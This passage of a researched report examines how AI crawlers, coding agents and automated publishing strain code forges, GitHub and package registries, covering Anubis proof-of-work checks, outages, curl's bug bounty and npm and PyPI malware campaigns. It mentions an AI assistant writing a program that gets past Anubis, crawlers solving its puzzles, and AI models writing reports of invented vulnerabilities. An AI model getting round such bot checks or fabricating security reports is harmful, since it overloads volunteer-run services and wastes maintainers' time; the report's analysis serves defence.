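Reported waiting times for proof-of-work checks also vary widely. Fudzilla (2025) described waits of up to two minutes for phone users opening GNOME's pages. *Placing GitLab behind Anubis* (Gamari, 2025) reports a measured wait of less than a second on a laptop at another forge.

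The crawler's figures assume a new puzzle for every visit. If it reuses each cookie for 100 pages, the cost of the puzzles falls by a factor of 100. The figures also leave out the memory that a full browser needs and the price of the home connections, which may well cost a crawler more than the puzzles do.

### The dispute over proof of work

Anubis borrows its method from Hashcash, an early proposal against email spam. Spammers earn very little per message, so even a tiny computing cost for each one might make spam unprofitable. AI companies can spend much more per page. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher quoted by Pinggy, called the cost "literally nothing" for a company with a cloud budget in the tens of millions. Corbet, an editor at LWN, had not been much tempted to install such a system because he expected scrapers to simply add code that solves the puzzles.

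The checks also burden people they aren't meant to stop. Zakaria (2026), whose AI assistant wrote a program that gets past Anubis, objects that a scraper can solve one puzzle and then load many pages, while a person has to wait. When kernel.org raised the difficulty from four zeros to five, Ryabitsev said it made people's phones "uncomfortably warm". People who turn JavaScript off cannot solve the puzzle.

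In *docs/design*, Iaso gives a different purpose for Anubis's proof of work, which is to check that clients are genuine. On that view, the amount of computation matters less than making a crawler run a modern browser, which simple scraping programs could not do. Iaso also says in *Avoiding becoming the lone dependency peg with load-bearing anime* that people see the puzzle page for only about three seconds on average. Anubis now offers a check that works without JavaScript, and SourceHut lets anyone who logs in skip the puzzle.

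Defenders in the Hacker News discussion added that the cookie lets the operator count a crawler's requests. The operator can then rate-limit a crawler that keeps its cookie, and a crawler that discards it has to solve another puzzle. This is a good argument for limiting requests per cookie, but it doesn't show that the puzzle deters crawlers. At a difficulty of four zeros, a crawler that changed its IP address and solved a new puzzle every four pages would pay less than 50 cents per million pages, even if it used ordinary browsers.

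### Whether crawlers now get through

Anubis worked well at first. SourceHut turned it on for its repository pages on 24 March 2025 and closed the incident. At about the same time, only 3.2 per cent of requests to GNOME's GitLab passed the proof-of-work check, according to Pinggy. Some of the rest may have come from people who gave up or had no JavaScript, but most were probably from bots.

By August 2025, crawlers were solving the puzzles at Codeberg and slowing the site badly, according to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*. Codeberg traced some of them to networks that Huawei operates.

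A year later, scrapers at kernel.org were solving the five-zero puzzle. Ryabitsev-Prime estimated in one post that the defences stopped about 45 per cent of requests, and the later report put the figure at two thirds. Only about 2 per cent of requests seemed to come from people. Anubis still helps, because without it kernel.org might need two or three times as many cores to serve scrapers. But the scrapers that get through still use more processor time than clones and legitimate browsing combined.

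GNOME said Anubis had given good results, but replaced it in 2026 with Fastly's commercial bot filter, which Fastly provides as a sponsor. Few volunteer projects can rely on such sponsorship. In the GHC discussion, one developer called running their own forge a "humongous failure" and argued for moving to a hosted service with more staff.

### Training crawlers, agents and build systems

Operators usually blame AI training for this traffic, and logs can support that for crawlers that give their names. Najera (2025) analysed a small Git server that had received 3.5 million requests from OpenAI's crawlers, 15 per cent of them for pages that did not exist. Git programs had made 2,695 requests and downloaded about 21 megabytes, or 0.3 per cent of the amount downloaded by ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler for collecting training data. Both companies use other names for programs that fetch a page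 at a user's request.

Crawlers that hide their identity are harder to attribute. Those at kernel.org request random commits, many of them old, from hundreds of near-identical copies of one repository. An agent fixing a bug would need a few relevant pages or a clone, so this looks like bulk copying. The purpose could be AI training, but crawling for a search index or for data resale would leave the same traces. When someone in Ryabitsev's thread asked where the traffic came from, the reply was "we don't know", with AI training as "a best guess".

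Some of the requests must come from agents. A coding agent can open pages in an automated browser on its user's computer, so its traffic looks much like that of a person or a disguised crawler on a home connection. No forge has published a count of such visits. Agents that only clone code do not face the check at SourceHut, where Anubis covers web pages but not Git commands.

Blocking crawlers also affects people who use chatbots to search. Prodromou complained that documents on Codeberg had become invisible to these users, and someone replied that the server load had left Codeberg little choice.

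Build systems cause a separate problem. *GNOME GitLab Git traffic caching* (Veri, 2026) attributes GNOME's large data transfer bill to automated tests. Hundreds of these run in parallel, and most start by fetching the same repository. For a while, GNOME redirected anonymous clones to its copies on GitHub to save money. Ordinary caches cannot help because they ignore the body of a request, where a Git program lists the commits it has and wants. Veri's solution labels each stored response with a SHA-256 hash of the request body. Two test runs that need the same commits send identical requests, so the second gets the stored response. Agents that clone a public project into fresh sandboxes would often benefit in the same way.

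### Fewer pages and new rules

Because proof-of-work puzzles no longer keep enough scrapers out, kernel.org plans to serve fewer pages and make them easier for its servers to produce. Ryabitsev is looking at generating the pages for older commits once and storing them as files. The site may also turn off some kinds of page and require a login or a formal request for those that use the most server resources. These changes would reduce the load regardless of who sends the requests, though casual readers would find the site less convenient.

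Codeberg's members voted 358 to 144 in July 2026 to change its terms of use to restrict "vibe-coded" projects, which are built mainly by prompting an AI model. SourceHut (2026) went further with a ban, effective 10 September, on new original content written with the help of generative AI.

Codeberg and SourceHut both say such projects use far more storage and automated testing than their few users justify, though neither has published figures. Hardware prices make this worse. A type of drive that Codeberg once bought for €700 now costs €3,700. SourceHut says it adopted its rules mainly for political and ethical reasons. Neither forge plans to scan for AI-written code. The rules will do little about crawlers, which ignored SourceHut's earlier terms and still cause outages there. SourceHut advises projects that want to keep using AI to run their own forge or consider a commercial host such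 as GitHub.

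## GitHub: commits and pull requests from coding agents

Unlike SourceHut, which restricts agents, GitHub encourages them. It sells its own coding agent, Copilot, and its owner, Microsoft, can pay for more servers. Crawlers strain small forges by reading their pages, but GitHub is struggling because people and agents are making far more commits and pull requests than its engineers had planned for.

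### Growth since October 2025

In October 2025 GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 its engineers had decided they needed to design for 30 times the current scale. GitHub (2026) attributed this mainly to a rapid change in how people build software, with agent use rising sharply since the second half of December 2025.

When GitHub published that explanation in late April, its monthly peaks were 1.4 billion commits and 90 million merged pull requests. By August it was handling 2.9 billion commits and about 130 million merged pull requests a month, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. In 2025 it averaged 43.2 million merged pull requests a month, according to that year's *Octoverse*, GitHub's annual activity report.

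Commits grew faster than merged pull requests, from about 16 per merged pull request in April to 22 in August. This is perhaps partly because an agent may commit after nearly every action, while a person usually commits a finished change. Commit counts therefore exaggerate the growth in finished work.

Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. GitHub seems to have counted these commits differently from those in the earlier figures, so the number probably did not jump from 2.9 to 7.38 billion in a month. The earlier figures were no more than 1.4 billion a month up to April and 2.9 billion a month up to August. Even with 7.38 billion in September, the total for the twelve months to the end of that month would be less than 29 billion, but GitHub logged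 34.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026).

Monthly pushes, each of which sends one or more commits to the host, rose from 0.69 billion to 3.35 billion in a year. Total Git activity, which must be mostly reads such as clones, only slightly more than doubled, from 218 billion events in September 2025 to 473 billion in August 2026. Pushes are still less than 1 per cent of the total, but they are the hardest part to spread over more machines.

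### What one pull request sets off

GitHub lists twelve systems that a single pull request can touch. The agent's commits go to Git storage, and a database records the pull request. GitHub then checks whether the change would merge cleanly with the project's main branch and whether it meets the project's rules, such as a required approval or a passing test. GitHub Actions, the company's build system, may run the tests on many machines, each of which clones the code again. Background jobs update the search index, notify people who follow the project and send webhooks, which are automatic messages to outside services. Many of these steps include a permission check, which requires a database query if the result isn't cached.

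If the agent pushes a correction, much of this happens again. A slowdown in one system can also spread to the others. When a cache fails to respond, for example, the database gets the extra queries, and programs that wait too long for the database resend their requests.

GitHub's current Git storage system, Spokes, keeps five full copies of each repository by default, and every copy takes part in every write. A push is therefore only as fast as the slowest of the five servers. If each server independently has a 1 per cent chance of being slow at any moment, a push to five copies meets at least one slow server 4.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^5), and a push to ten copies does so 9.6 per cent of the time. More copies help with reads but slow down writes, and agents cause more of both, since each push can lead to thousands of reads by build systems and code scanners.

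According to Smith, servers in the replacement have to agree only on when a branch moves to a new commit. Storing the files and scanning them for leaked passwords can happen separately. In GitHub's internal benchmarks, the replacement handled up to 35 times as many writes in the same time. Raman and Celenza (2026), in *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture*, describe the aim as letting thousands of agents push to one repository at once.

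GitHub has been buying and renting hardware. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that GitHub added 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during 2026. GitHub has also been moving to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which carried 12 per cent of the platform's load in May and 58 per cent by the time of GitHub's post on the August outage. *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (White and Dye, 2026) reports that by October, Azure held a copy of all but one in ten million of GitHub's repositories.

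### How retries prolonged the August 17 outage

On 17 August 2026 GitHub's traffic reached a new peak and overloaded one data centre. A small proxy handling a service's network traffic reached its limit on simultaneous requests, and GitHub's automatic scaling did not add more copies. Requests backed up until several load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, had no capacity for new connections. The load balancers also carried user identity checks, so logins, pull requests, Actions, Copilot and many other functions began to fail together.

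GitHub (2026) reports that a bug in client software then slowed recovery. Programs that failed to get a Copilot login token kept requesting one, which greatly increased traffic to one internal service.

A simplified example shows why such an overload can last after the peak has passed. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second, but becomes so slow when overloaded that clients give up before their answers arrive. If each client tries three more times, 800 requests a second become 3,200. The server stays overloaded, even though it could have handled the original 800. Random waiting times spread the retries out but do not reduce their number. A retry budget that limits retries to 10 per cent of the original requests would reduce the total to at most 880 a second, so the server could recover.

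GitHub's engineers first shifted some traffic to another data centre and reduced retries. They then stopped the overloaded load balancers and blocked the requests that were triggering retries, and service broadly recovered at once. To clear the remaining login errors, they had to let traffic back in gradually. GitHub reported the length of the outage as 7 hours 35 minutes in one account and 7 hours 47 minutes in another. The company has since begun to apply retry limits and budgets between its services.

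### Capacity failures and other faults

Three of GitHub's five incidents in August were failures of capacity, and two began with outside suppliers.

| Date | Length | What failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 10 h 42 min | Actions | Capacity: a routine update briefly took some servers out of use, and the rest could not carry the load |
| 17 August | 7 h 35 min | Logins and most services | Capacity: a traffic peak exceeded the limits of one data centre |
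| 20 August | 9 h 54 min | Status of Copilot agent tasks | A supplier's regional database outage |
| 26 August | 2 h 50 min | Actions | Capacity: a burst of events overloaded a shared database |
| 27 August | 2 h 8 min | One AI model offered in Copilot | A fault at the company serving the model |

The capacity failures accounted for 21 of the 33 hours. GitHub had by then added more than 3 million processor cores, but extra cores do not help when a shared database or proxy has reached its own limit. Bugs also slowed recovery on both 6 and 17 August. On the 6th, a bug gave test machines cancelled jobs, which they kept trying to start.

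Neither of the two incidents that prompted the April post is evidence that agent traffic overloaded GitHub's systems. On 23 April, GitHub's merge queue, which combines approved pull requests in order, produced wrong results that undid earlier changes, affecting 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* attributes this to a bug that GitHub had introduced. On 27 April, an overloaded search system stopped returning results, and GitHub thought the likely cause was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Agent traffic may still have pushed GitHub to change its systems in a hurry.

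The number of incidents is a poor measure of whether GitHub's reliability is improving. GitHub (2026) counted ten in April. Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counted eight in July, and Oleksy's September and October reports list two and eight. August had only five, but one of them disrupted most of the site for a working day. Some of the individual repairs are more encouraging. A new protection against Git overload let GitHub serve 6.4 per cent more traffic while cutting the longest delays by 78 per cent. Moving a third of Actions jobs to spare machines gave GitHub room for an estimated three more months of growth.

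### How much of the growth comes from agents

GitHub has better evidence of agent activity than the package registries do, because agents often leave identifiable marks on the work they submit. According to EconoTimes, GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September that began with an agent's draft. They made up more than 40 per cent of the total, up from 17 per cent in March.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the growth came from agents. Agents started about six times as many pull requests in September as in March, so their March number was about 18 million, out of some 108 million in total. The September total was at most 275 million, an increase of up to about 167 million. Agents started about 92 million of the additional pull requests, or at least 55 per cent. The rest, up to 75 million, had no agent draft that GitHub recognised.

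GitHub had a reason to highlight these numbers. It released them at its annual conference, where it also launched new Copilot products (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*). But it did not attribute the rise to any single factor, and the share is also large in outside counts of public code.

The most detailed of these is Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which found an agent's mark on 21 per cent of the 1,805 most recent public pull requests at two moments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 19.4 per cent of the sample. Another 8.4 per cent came from dependency bots, older programs that propose routine version updates. In a separate count for October, covering 32 programming languages, 30.1 per cent of public pull requests had an agent's mark, ranging from 16.3 per cent for Vue to 42.6 per cent for Swift. The margin of error for a random sample of 1,805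 is only about two percentage points either way, so the two results differ mainly because they cover different pull requests.

Amplifying describes all of its counts as lower bounds because they depend on labels. An agent with its own bot account is easy to recognise. Others add a line to the commit message or a standard phrase to the pull request. These labels can be lost; for example, squashing several commits into one may drop the agent's line. The local version of OpenAI's Codex and many agents built into code editors work under the developer's own name.

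A change in labelling can also look like a change in use. Cursor, an AI code editor, signed almost no commits before February 2026, then about a million a month that spring.

Labelled public work is a small share of GitHub's totals. The six agents that Amplifying follows most closely opened about 2.1 million labelled pull requests in the latest week, or about 9 million a month, compared with GitHub's count of 110 million. At 3 million a week, Claude Code's labelled commits make up less than 0.2 per cent of the 7.38 billion commits GitHub recorded in September. Private repositories and missing labels probably explain much of the gap, but ordinary automation also writes commits. The evidence that agents drive the growth is therefore fairly good for pull requests but much weaker for commits.

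A company can measure agent traffic more exactly on its own servers. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, attributes a roughly tenfold increase in its internal Git traffic to growing use of coding agents. It found that the agents fetch code far more heavily and more often than even its most active programmers.

### A rate limit that the agents did not trip

Still, it is easy to blame agents for rate limiting too soon. *I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (Cockayne, 2026) describes running more than twenty agent sessions through one account on GitLab, a rival code host. In October GitLab introduced new limits for free accounts, and Cockayne began getting 429 ("Too Many Requests") errors. The agents seemed the obvious cause, so Cockayne started giving them separate accounts.

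The agents were idle overnight, but the limit tripped again the next morning within minutes of Cockayne starting work. GitLab's replies include a count of the requests made in the current period. One agent session read that count every ten seconds while another logged which programs on Cockayne's computer were contacting GitLab. The server where the agents ran made no requests apart from these readings. The count jumped from 9 to 78 in ten seconds as Cockayne was opening several merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) in a browser.

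Each page seems to have made 25 to 35 further requests to load the changes, comments and test results, so four pages could use up the burst limit of 100 requests given in the error message. Cockayne had triggered these requests by hand, but the agents had written the merge requests that needed review. Nobody could have learned either fact from a log of requests by account.

### The review load on maintainers

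Adding servers does not reduce the work of volunteers who review strangers' pull requests. *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead* (Hiller, 2026) reports that GitHub warned in February 2026 of a widening gap between the number of contributors and the number of maintainers. Low-quality generated pull requests, often called "AI slop", were making it worse by taking up maintainers' time.

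If volunteers on a hypothetical project have ten hours a week for review and each pull request takes half an hour, they can review 20 a week. If agents help outsiders send 60 a week, the backlog grows by 40 each week. A good contribution may then wait months behind bad ones, because nobody can tell them apart without reading them.

That same month GitHub gave projects settings to turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. Some projects had already made their own rules. In January 2026 the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, restricted AI-assisted pull requests to problems they had already agreed to fix. The drawing tool tldraw began closing outsiders' pull requests automatically. Such rules save time, but a blanket closure also turns away newcomers who would have done good work, with or without an agent.

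Amplifying found that, among recent pull requests that had been either merged or closed, 91.6 per cent of Claude Code's, 86.4 per cent of Codex's and 68.4 per cent of Copilot's were merged. These rates do not show how volunteers judge contributions from strangers, because many developers merge their own agents' work into their own projects. Of 268 merged agent pull requests in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, 56 per cent had no human reviewer other than the author, so a high merge rate may reflect a lack of review rather than good code.

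### AI-written security reports and curl's bug bounty

A maintainer can leave a pull request for a new feature unread for a month, but an unread security report might describe a flaw that attackers are about to use. AI models can write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist, with invented function names or crash logs. Bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, give people a reason to send these false reports.

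curl is a program and code library for transferring data, and a very large number of devices and applications use it. Its bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was receiving about two security reports a week. Only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15 per cent in earlier years.

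Three or four of the seven people on curl's security team read each report, usually for half an hour but sometimes for up to three hours. Even with three people reading for half an hour each, a report takes 1.5 hours of work. Not counting fixes, the team spends about 10 hours on reports for each real vulnerability when 15 per cent of reports are valid, and 30 hours when 5 per cent are.

AI does not account for all of this. Stenberg classed about 20 per cent of the 2025 reports as AI slop, and roughly three quarters were neither slop nor valid. People sent poor reports to bounty programmes long before AI models could write them, though some of the remaining 2025 reports may have involved AI that the team did not notice.

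The project first asked reporters to disclose their use of AI and threatened to ban those who sent slop. It ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, hoping that fewer people would send careless reports without a reward.

But AI tools had also found real bugs in curl. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults found with AI-based code analysers, which led to about 50 fixes. Most were for ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, but curl's developers had missed them despite years of testing with other tools. Many bounty hunters evidently lacked Rogers's skill in choosing the tools and judging their output.

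By April 2026, Stenberg said curl was receiving less slop, but the number of reports had kept rising. Many were very good, and they were taking hours of each day. Better models may have contributed as much to this change as the end of the bounty, since the two came within a few months of each other. GitHub says its Advisory Database, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, is also processing more reports than ever.

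Valid reports can be more work than false ones. The team can close a false report once someone has disproved it, but a real vulnerability also needs a fix, tests, a new release and a public warning, usually from the same few volunteers.

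## PyPI and npm: automated and malicious publishing

Most users get a security fix only when the maintainers publish a new release, so more fixes mean more uploads for package registries to handle. OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) reports that registries expect three to five times as many uploads because AI tools are finding so many vulnerabilities. Uploads to PyPI have already grown a great deal.

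### Growth in uploads

PyPI gained 130,000 new packages in 2025, or about 356 a day. By May 2026 it was gaining nearly 900 a day, OpenSSF reported, though that may have been a busy month. At a Python conference in 2026, PyPI's safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, gave a range of 8,000 to 24,000 new packages a month, or roughly 270 to 800 a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Some months were therefore slower than the 2025 average.

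Releases of all packages, old and new, have grown more slowly. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), a post by the developer of a malware scanner called hexora, found about 30 per cent more releases a week than in 2025. It also lists the packages with the most releases in a single day, and nine of the 15 entries date from 2025. One package on the list, esdd-client, had 392 releases on 4 March 2026, one every 3.7 minutes, after 389 the day before. Nobody would publish that often by hand, but a build system that publishes after every change could, whether a person or an agent made the changes.

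The post attributes the 30 per cent rise to AI because many recent packages look as if an AI model wrote them, and many are tools for building agents. This is good evidence that AI helped to write some of the new packages, but it doesn't show how much of the growth they account for. Agents often label their pull requests on GitHub, so people can count them, but nobody has published a similar count for uploads to PyPI. The timing of the rise is consistent with AI being a cause, and it would be surprising if making code easier to write did not lead to more packages.

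### What an upload costs

PyPI received 3.9 million files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. Installable files take up roughly 36 terabytes. Another 36 terabytes from deleted releases and abandoned uploads remain in cold storage, a cheaper kind for rarely needed data, so deleting spam does not free all the space it used.

Storage is still a small part of the cost. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing all 72 terabytes would cost about $1,440 a month, far less than an engineer's salary. Handling malware reports, name disputes and lost accounts also takes people's time. OpenSSF's joint statement lists ten kinds of work that a registry should do and says no registry does all ten in depth.

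PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66 per cent of them within four hours and 92 per cent within a day (PyPI, 2025). Fiedler, its only full-time safety employee, did this with a handful of volunteers. Reports probably spent most of that time waiting to be handled, since in earlier figures published by the security company Socket, over 95 per cent of the reports that PyPI resolved within a day had taken less than a minute to handle.

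AI-written packages add to this work by triggering false alarms in malware scanners. Python's exec and eval functions run text as code. Malware authors use them to hide a program as scrambled text, which the package decodes and runs only on the victim's computer. Software for agents may have a legitimate reason to do something similar, because it has to run code that an AI model produces as text.

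hexora does not flag eval on its own, but it does when the code looks deliberately obscured or passes sensitive data to the function. One harmless package passed eval all of the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. Another stored Python code in a database in base64, an encoding that malware often uses, then decoded it and ran it with exec. hexora's developer thought both designs were unnecessary, but someone still had to read the code to find out that it was harmless.

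Even a very accurate scanner produces many false alarms at this volume. A scanner that wrongly flagged one file in every thousand would have raised about 11 false alarms a day on PyPI's 2025 uploads, twice the number of malware reports PyPI processed.

### Token farming on npm

The largest flood of packages on npm contained almost no code that malware scanners look for. The tea.xyz project rewards open source developers with cryptocurrency, partly according to how much other software depends on their packages. To earn more, spammers published huge numbers of nearly identical packages that listed one another as dependencies. Some packages also included a file naming the accounts to be paid. Researchers called the campaign IndonesianFoods because many package names combined Indonesian first names and dishes.

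The Hacker News (2025) reports that the publishing script removed a setting that protects private packages from accidental publication, made up a name and a version number, uploaded the package and started again. The article says this took 7 to 10 seconds and produced about 17,000 packages a day. At that speed, one copy of the script would publish between 8,600 and 12,300 packages a day, so reaching 17,000 would take more than one copy.

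The counts rose as researchers looked further. OpenSourceMalware's *IndonesianFoods Worm Publishes 86,000+ Malicious NPM Packages* linked the packages to 60 accounts, nine of which had exactly 5,250 each. The identical counts suggest a cap, perhaps on how many results the researcher could retrieve, in which case the true number was higher. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* (2025) nearly doubled the total, and Sonatype later counted 169,538.

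Snyk's *Automated Package-Publication Incident IndonesianFoods in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) estimated only 4,000 to 5,000 packages and said the larger figures counted several versions of the same package. That is hard to reconcile with a script that invents a new name each time, or with single accounts that held more than 5,000 packages. But Snyk was probably right to reject the word "worm", which several other researchers had used, because a worm spreads from one computer to another without help and this script did nothing until someone ran it by hand. Most likely, a few people ran an ordinary script to earn tokens, and none of these researchers reported that an AI agent was involved.

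Some of the packages stayed on npm for almost two years. Security scanners mostly look for harmful behaviour during installation, and installing these packages only made npm fetch more of the spam as dependencies. AWS found them in October and November 2025 with a rule that looked for the payment file, copied code, predictable names and circular dependencies. GitHub then removed the packages.

### Shai-Hulud

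Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages, first appeared in September 2025. An infected release usually runs the worm's code before installation finishes. The worm searches the computer for passwords and access tokens, including the npm tokens that let a program publish without logging in. If it finds an npm token, it adds itself to other packages that the token's owner can publish and uploads new versions of them. Other developers and build systems install those versions, and the process repeats.

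Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* reports that the first wave infected more than 500 packages within days. Many security tools had begun to check the scripts that npm runs at installation, so a later wave, in June 2026, started instead from binding.gyp, a file of build instructions, according to Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026). That month, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's packages, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks.

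On 4 August 2026, attackers released a variant called ChainDrop through keyv, a storage library with more than 600 million downloads in the previous month. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that the worm used stolen credentials to infect every other package that keyv's maintainer could publish. The affected packages had a combined total of more than 1.3 billion downloads a month. Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages and the security firm Aikido found more than 1,300, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

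People wrote the worm and broke into the first accounts. According to the researchers, it then copied itself by following fixed instructions, with no AI model choosing the next step. An agent could still help it spread by installing an infected release in a sandbox that contains an npm token, which the worm could use just as it would on a programmer's laptop.

### The August 2026 dropper campaign

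In the same week as ChainDrop, a separate campaign put more than 700 packages on npm in 48 hours, about one every four minutes. Most of the packages that researchers described were fake software kits for payments and mobile apps. A program that loaded one would download malware for Windows, macOS or Linux and leave it running in the background. If the download failed, the package could assemble the malware from small pieces of text stored in the domain name system, which normally translates domain names into IP addresses.

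OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* tracked 788 packages. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) listed 789 packages and 865 "artifacts", presumably because some packages had more than one version. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 "components". Aikido's figure of more than 1,300 is for ChainDrop, which is easy to confuse with this campaign because the two began a day apart.

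The publisher seems to have created accounts automatically and used each for only a handful of packages. The code varied slightly between packages, with different function and variable names, so a scanner looking for exact matches would miss most of the copies. npm's staff might therefore have to find and review each account and package separately while new ones kept arriving.

OpenSourceMalware calls this AI slopsquatting in its title, but says in the text only that the names appear to be AI-invented or random. Nobody has reported testing whether AI models suggest them. Dependency confusion may be a better explanation. Many of the version numbers began with 35, and Sonatype describes another campaign that used very high version numbers so that install tools would choose its packages over companies' private ones. The evidence that the publisher was Russian is also weak, consisting mainly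 of a Russian domain name, references to Russian financial companies and similarities to an earlier campaign.

The publisher was probably a person or group using scripts, who may have used an AI model to choose names or rewrite code. Researchers have not found autonomous agents behind any of these three floods, unlike the one that hit RubyGems in May 2026.

### Two totals that count different things

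Sonatype found 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* (2026). A Sonatype post puts the total for the past decade at 1.8 million. OpenSSF linked to that post in September 2026 but wrote that the number had reached 1.8 million "so far in 2026", which would be about four times the 2025 figure in less than nine months.

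| Period | New malicious packages reported by Sonatype | Sonatype's running total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 454,648 | more than 1.233 million |
| January to March 2026 | 21,764 | 1,346,867 |
| April to June 2026 | no separate figure | more than 1.8 million |

The running total rose by about 567,000 in the first half of 2026. OpenSSF may therefore be right that 2026 had already passed 2025, even though its figure is wrong. But the total can rise for reasons other than new uploads. It grew by about 114,000 in the first quarter, when Sonatype (2026) reported only 21,764 new packages. Sonatype may have added older packages or changed how it counts.

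The 2025 figure has a similar problem, because it depends on when Sonatype found each package. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* puts 394,877 of the year's packages in the last three months, mainly because of one automated campaign. The token-farming packages made up 37 per cent of the year's total, although some of them had been on npm since 2024.

"Malicious" is also a broad label. Sonatype classed 55.9 per cent of the 2025 packages as repository abuse, such as token farming and link spam. Another 27.5 per cent were potentially unwanted applications, including empty packages. Only 3.9 per cent, or about 17,700, stole passwords or other secrets. Sonatype sells a product that blocks malicious packages, so it benefits from alarming totals, but it published this breakdown itself.

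The number of malicious packages is a poor measure of how many people they reach. Databricks, a data and AI company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Only 7 per cent, or roughly 380, were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99 per cent of the downloads, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026). Floods of new packages mostly use up the registry's resources and its staff's time, while users face far more danger from a few compromised releases of software they already trust.

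### Controls on publishing

An upload quota that stops spam may do nothing about a hijacked account. The token farmers' script could publish 5,250 packages from one account in less than 15 hours. If npm had limited each account to 100 new packages a day, the same upload would have taken 53 days. The August campaign would have stayed under the limit by using many accounts. Shai-Hulud would have avoided it too, because the worm publishes new versions of existing packages. A quota on versions could slow the worm, but one that was too strict would also stop projects that release automatically many times a day.

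PyPI introduced a narrower limit in July 2026, when it began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). A Python release often consists of several files for different systems, and publishers could previously add more at any time. Someone with a stolen token could therefore add a malicious file to an old release that people already trusted. The thief can still publish a new version, but PyPI's administrators have fewer releases that mix legitimate and malicious files to sort out.

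Limits on new accounts work best against spammers who keep opening them. Veracode's *PyPI New Account Suspension Pauses Attacks* describes a script that created a new PyPI user after each takedown, usually within an hour. In 2023 PyPI stopped accepting new accounts and projects for a weekend, including legitimate ones, because malicious uploads had outpaced its administrators while several were on leave, according to TechRadar's *PyPl suspends new projects and user sign-ups following flood of malware*.

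PyPI later tried blocking particular email providers. In June and July 2025, accounts with inbox.ru addresses created 1,525 empty packages, 740 of them in one day. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) announced a ban on new registrations from that provider. PyPI had also been refusing outlook.com and hotmail.com addresses, which many legitimate users have. It accepts both again now that it has a better check for disposable addresses (PyPI, 2026). Checks on new accounts don't stop attackers from taking over existing ones.

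Two-factor login makes that harder by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. But attackers can use a fake login page to collect both the password and the code, then use them immediately. OffSeq's *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* warns that npm also lets publishers create tokens that last 90 days and skip the second factor. These tokens let automated builds publish without a person present, but a worm that finds one can publish too. Two-factor login also doesn't show that an account's owner is honest. The inbox.ru spammers set it up on their own accounts before uploading anything, according to Cyber Security News' *PyPI Bans Inbox.ru Domains Following Massive 1,500+ Fake Project Uploads* (2025).

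PyPI's administrators can limit the harm from a bad upload by quarantining the package, which blocks installs while they investigate. They can restore it if the report was wrong, so they don't have to be certain before they act, but somebody first has to notice the package. PyPI handles two thirds of its reports within four hours. The npm package keyv, with 600 million downloads a month, gets about 3.3 million in that time, though many of those would be of older, clean versions. To allow for such delays, some install tools have a cooldown, which blocks versions younger than a set age.

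The most ambitious control is trusted publishing, which ties each release to a verified build. Maintainers tell the registry which code repository and automated workflow may publish their package. When the workflow runs, the build system gives it a signed statement of its identity, which it exchanges with the registry for a short-lived token. Maintainers no longer need a long-lived token that a worm could steal. More than 50,000 PyPI projects use this method. A release can also carry a signature that records which workflow built it and from which commit.

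Microsoft (2026) describes how attackers got past this protection at AsyncAPI, an open source project that makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. The attackers opened a pull request containing their own code. A badly configured workflow ran that code and exposed the access token of the project's bot account. The attackers used the token to push changes to branches that publish automatically, and AsyncAPI's genuine workflow then built and released the poisoned packages. The packages' signatures were valid because they correctly recorded where the packages came from, but they could not show whether anyone at AsyncAPI had approved the changes.

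## Experiments on how often AI models invent package names

Slopsquatting depends on AI models inventing package names. Researchers have measured how often this happens by having models write hundreds of thousands of code samples and counting the packages named in them that do not exist.

### Why a model invents a name

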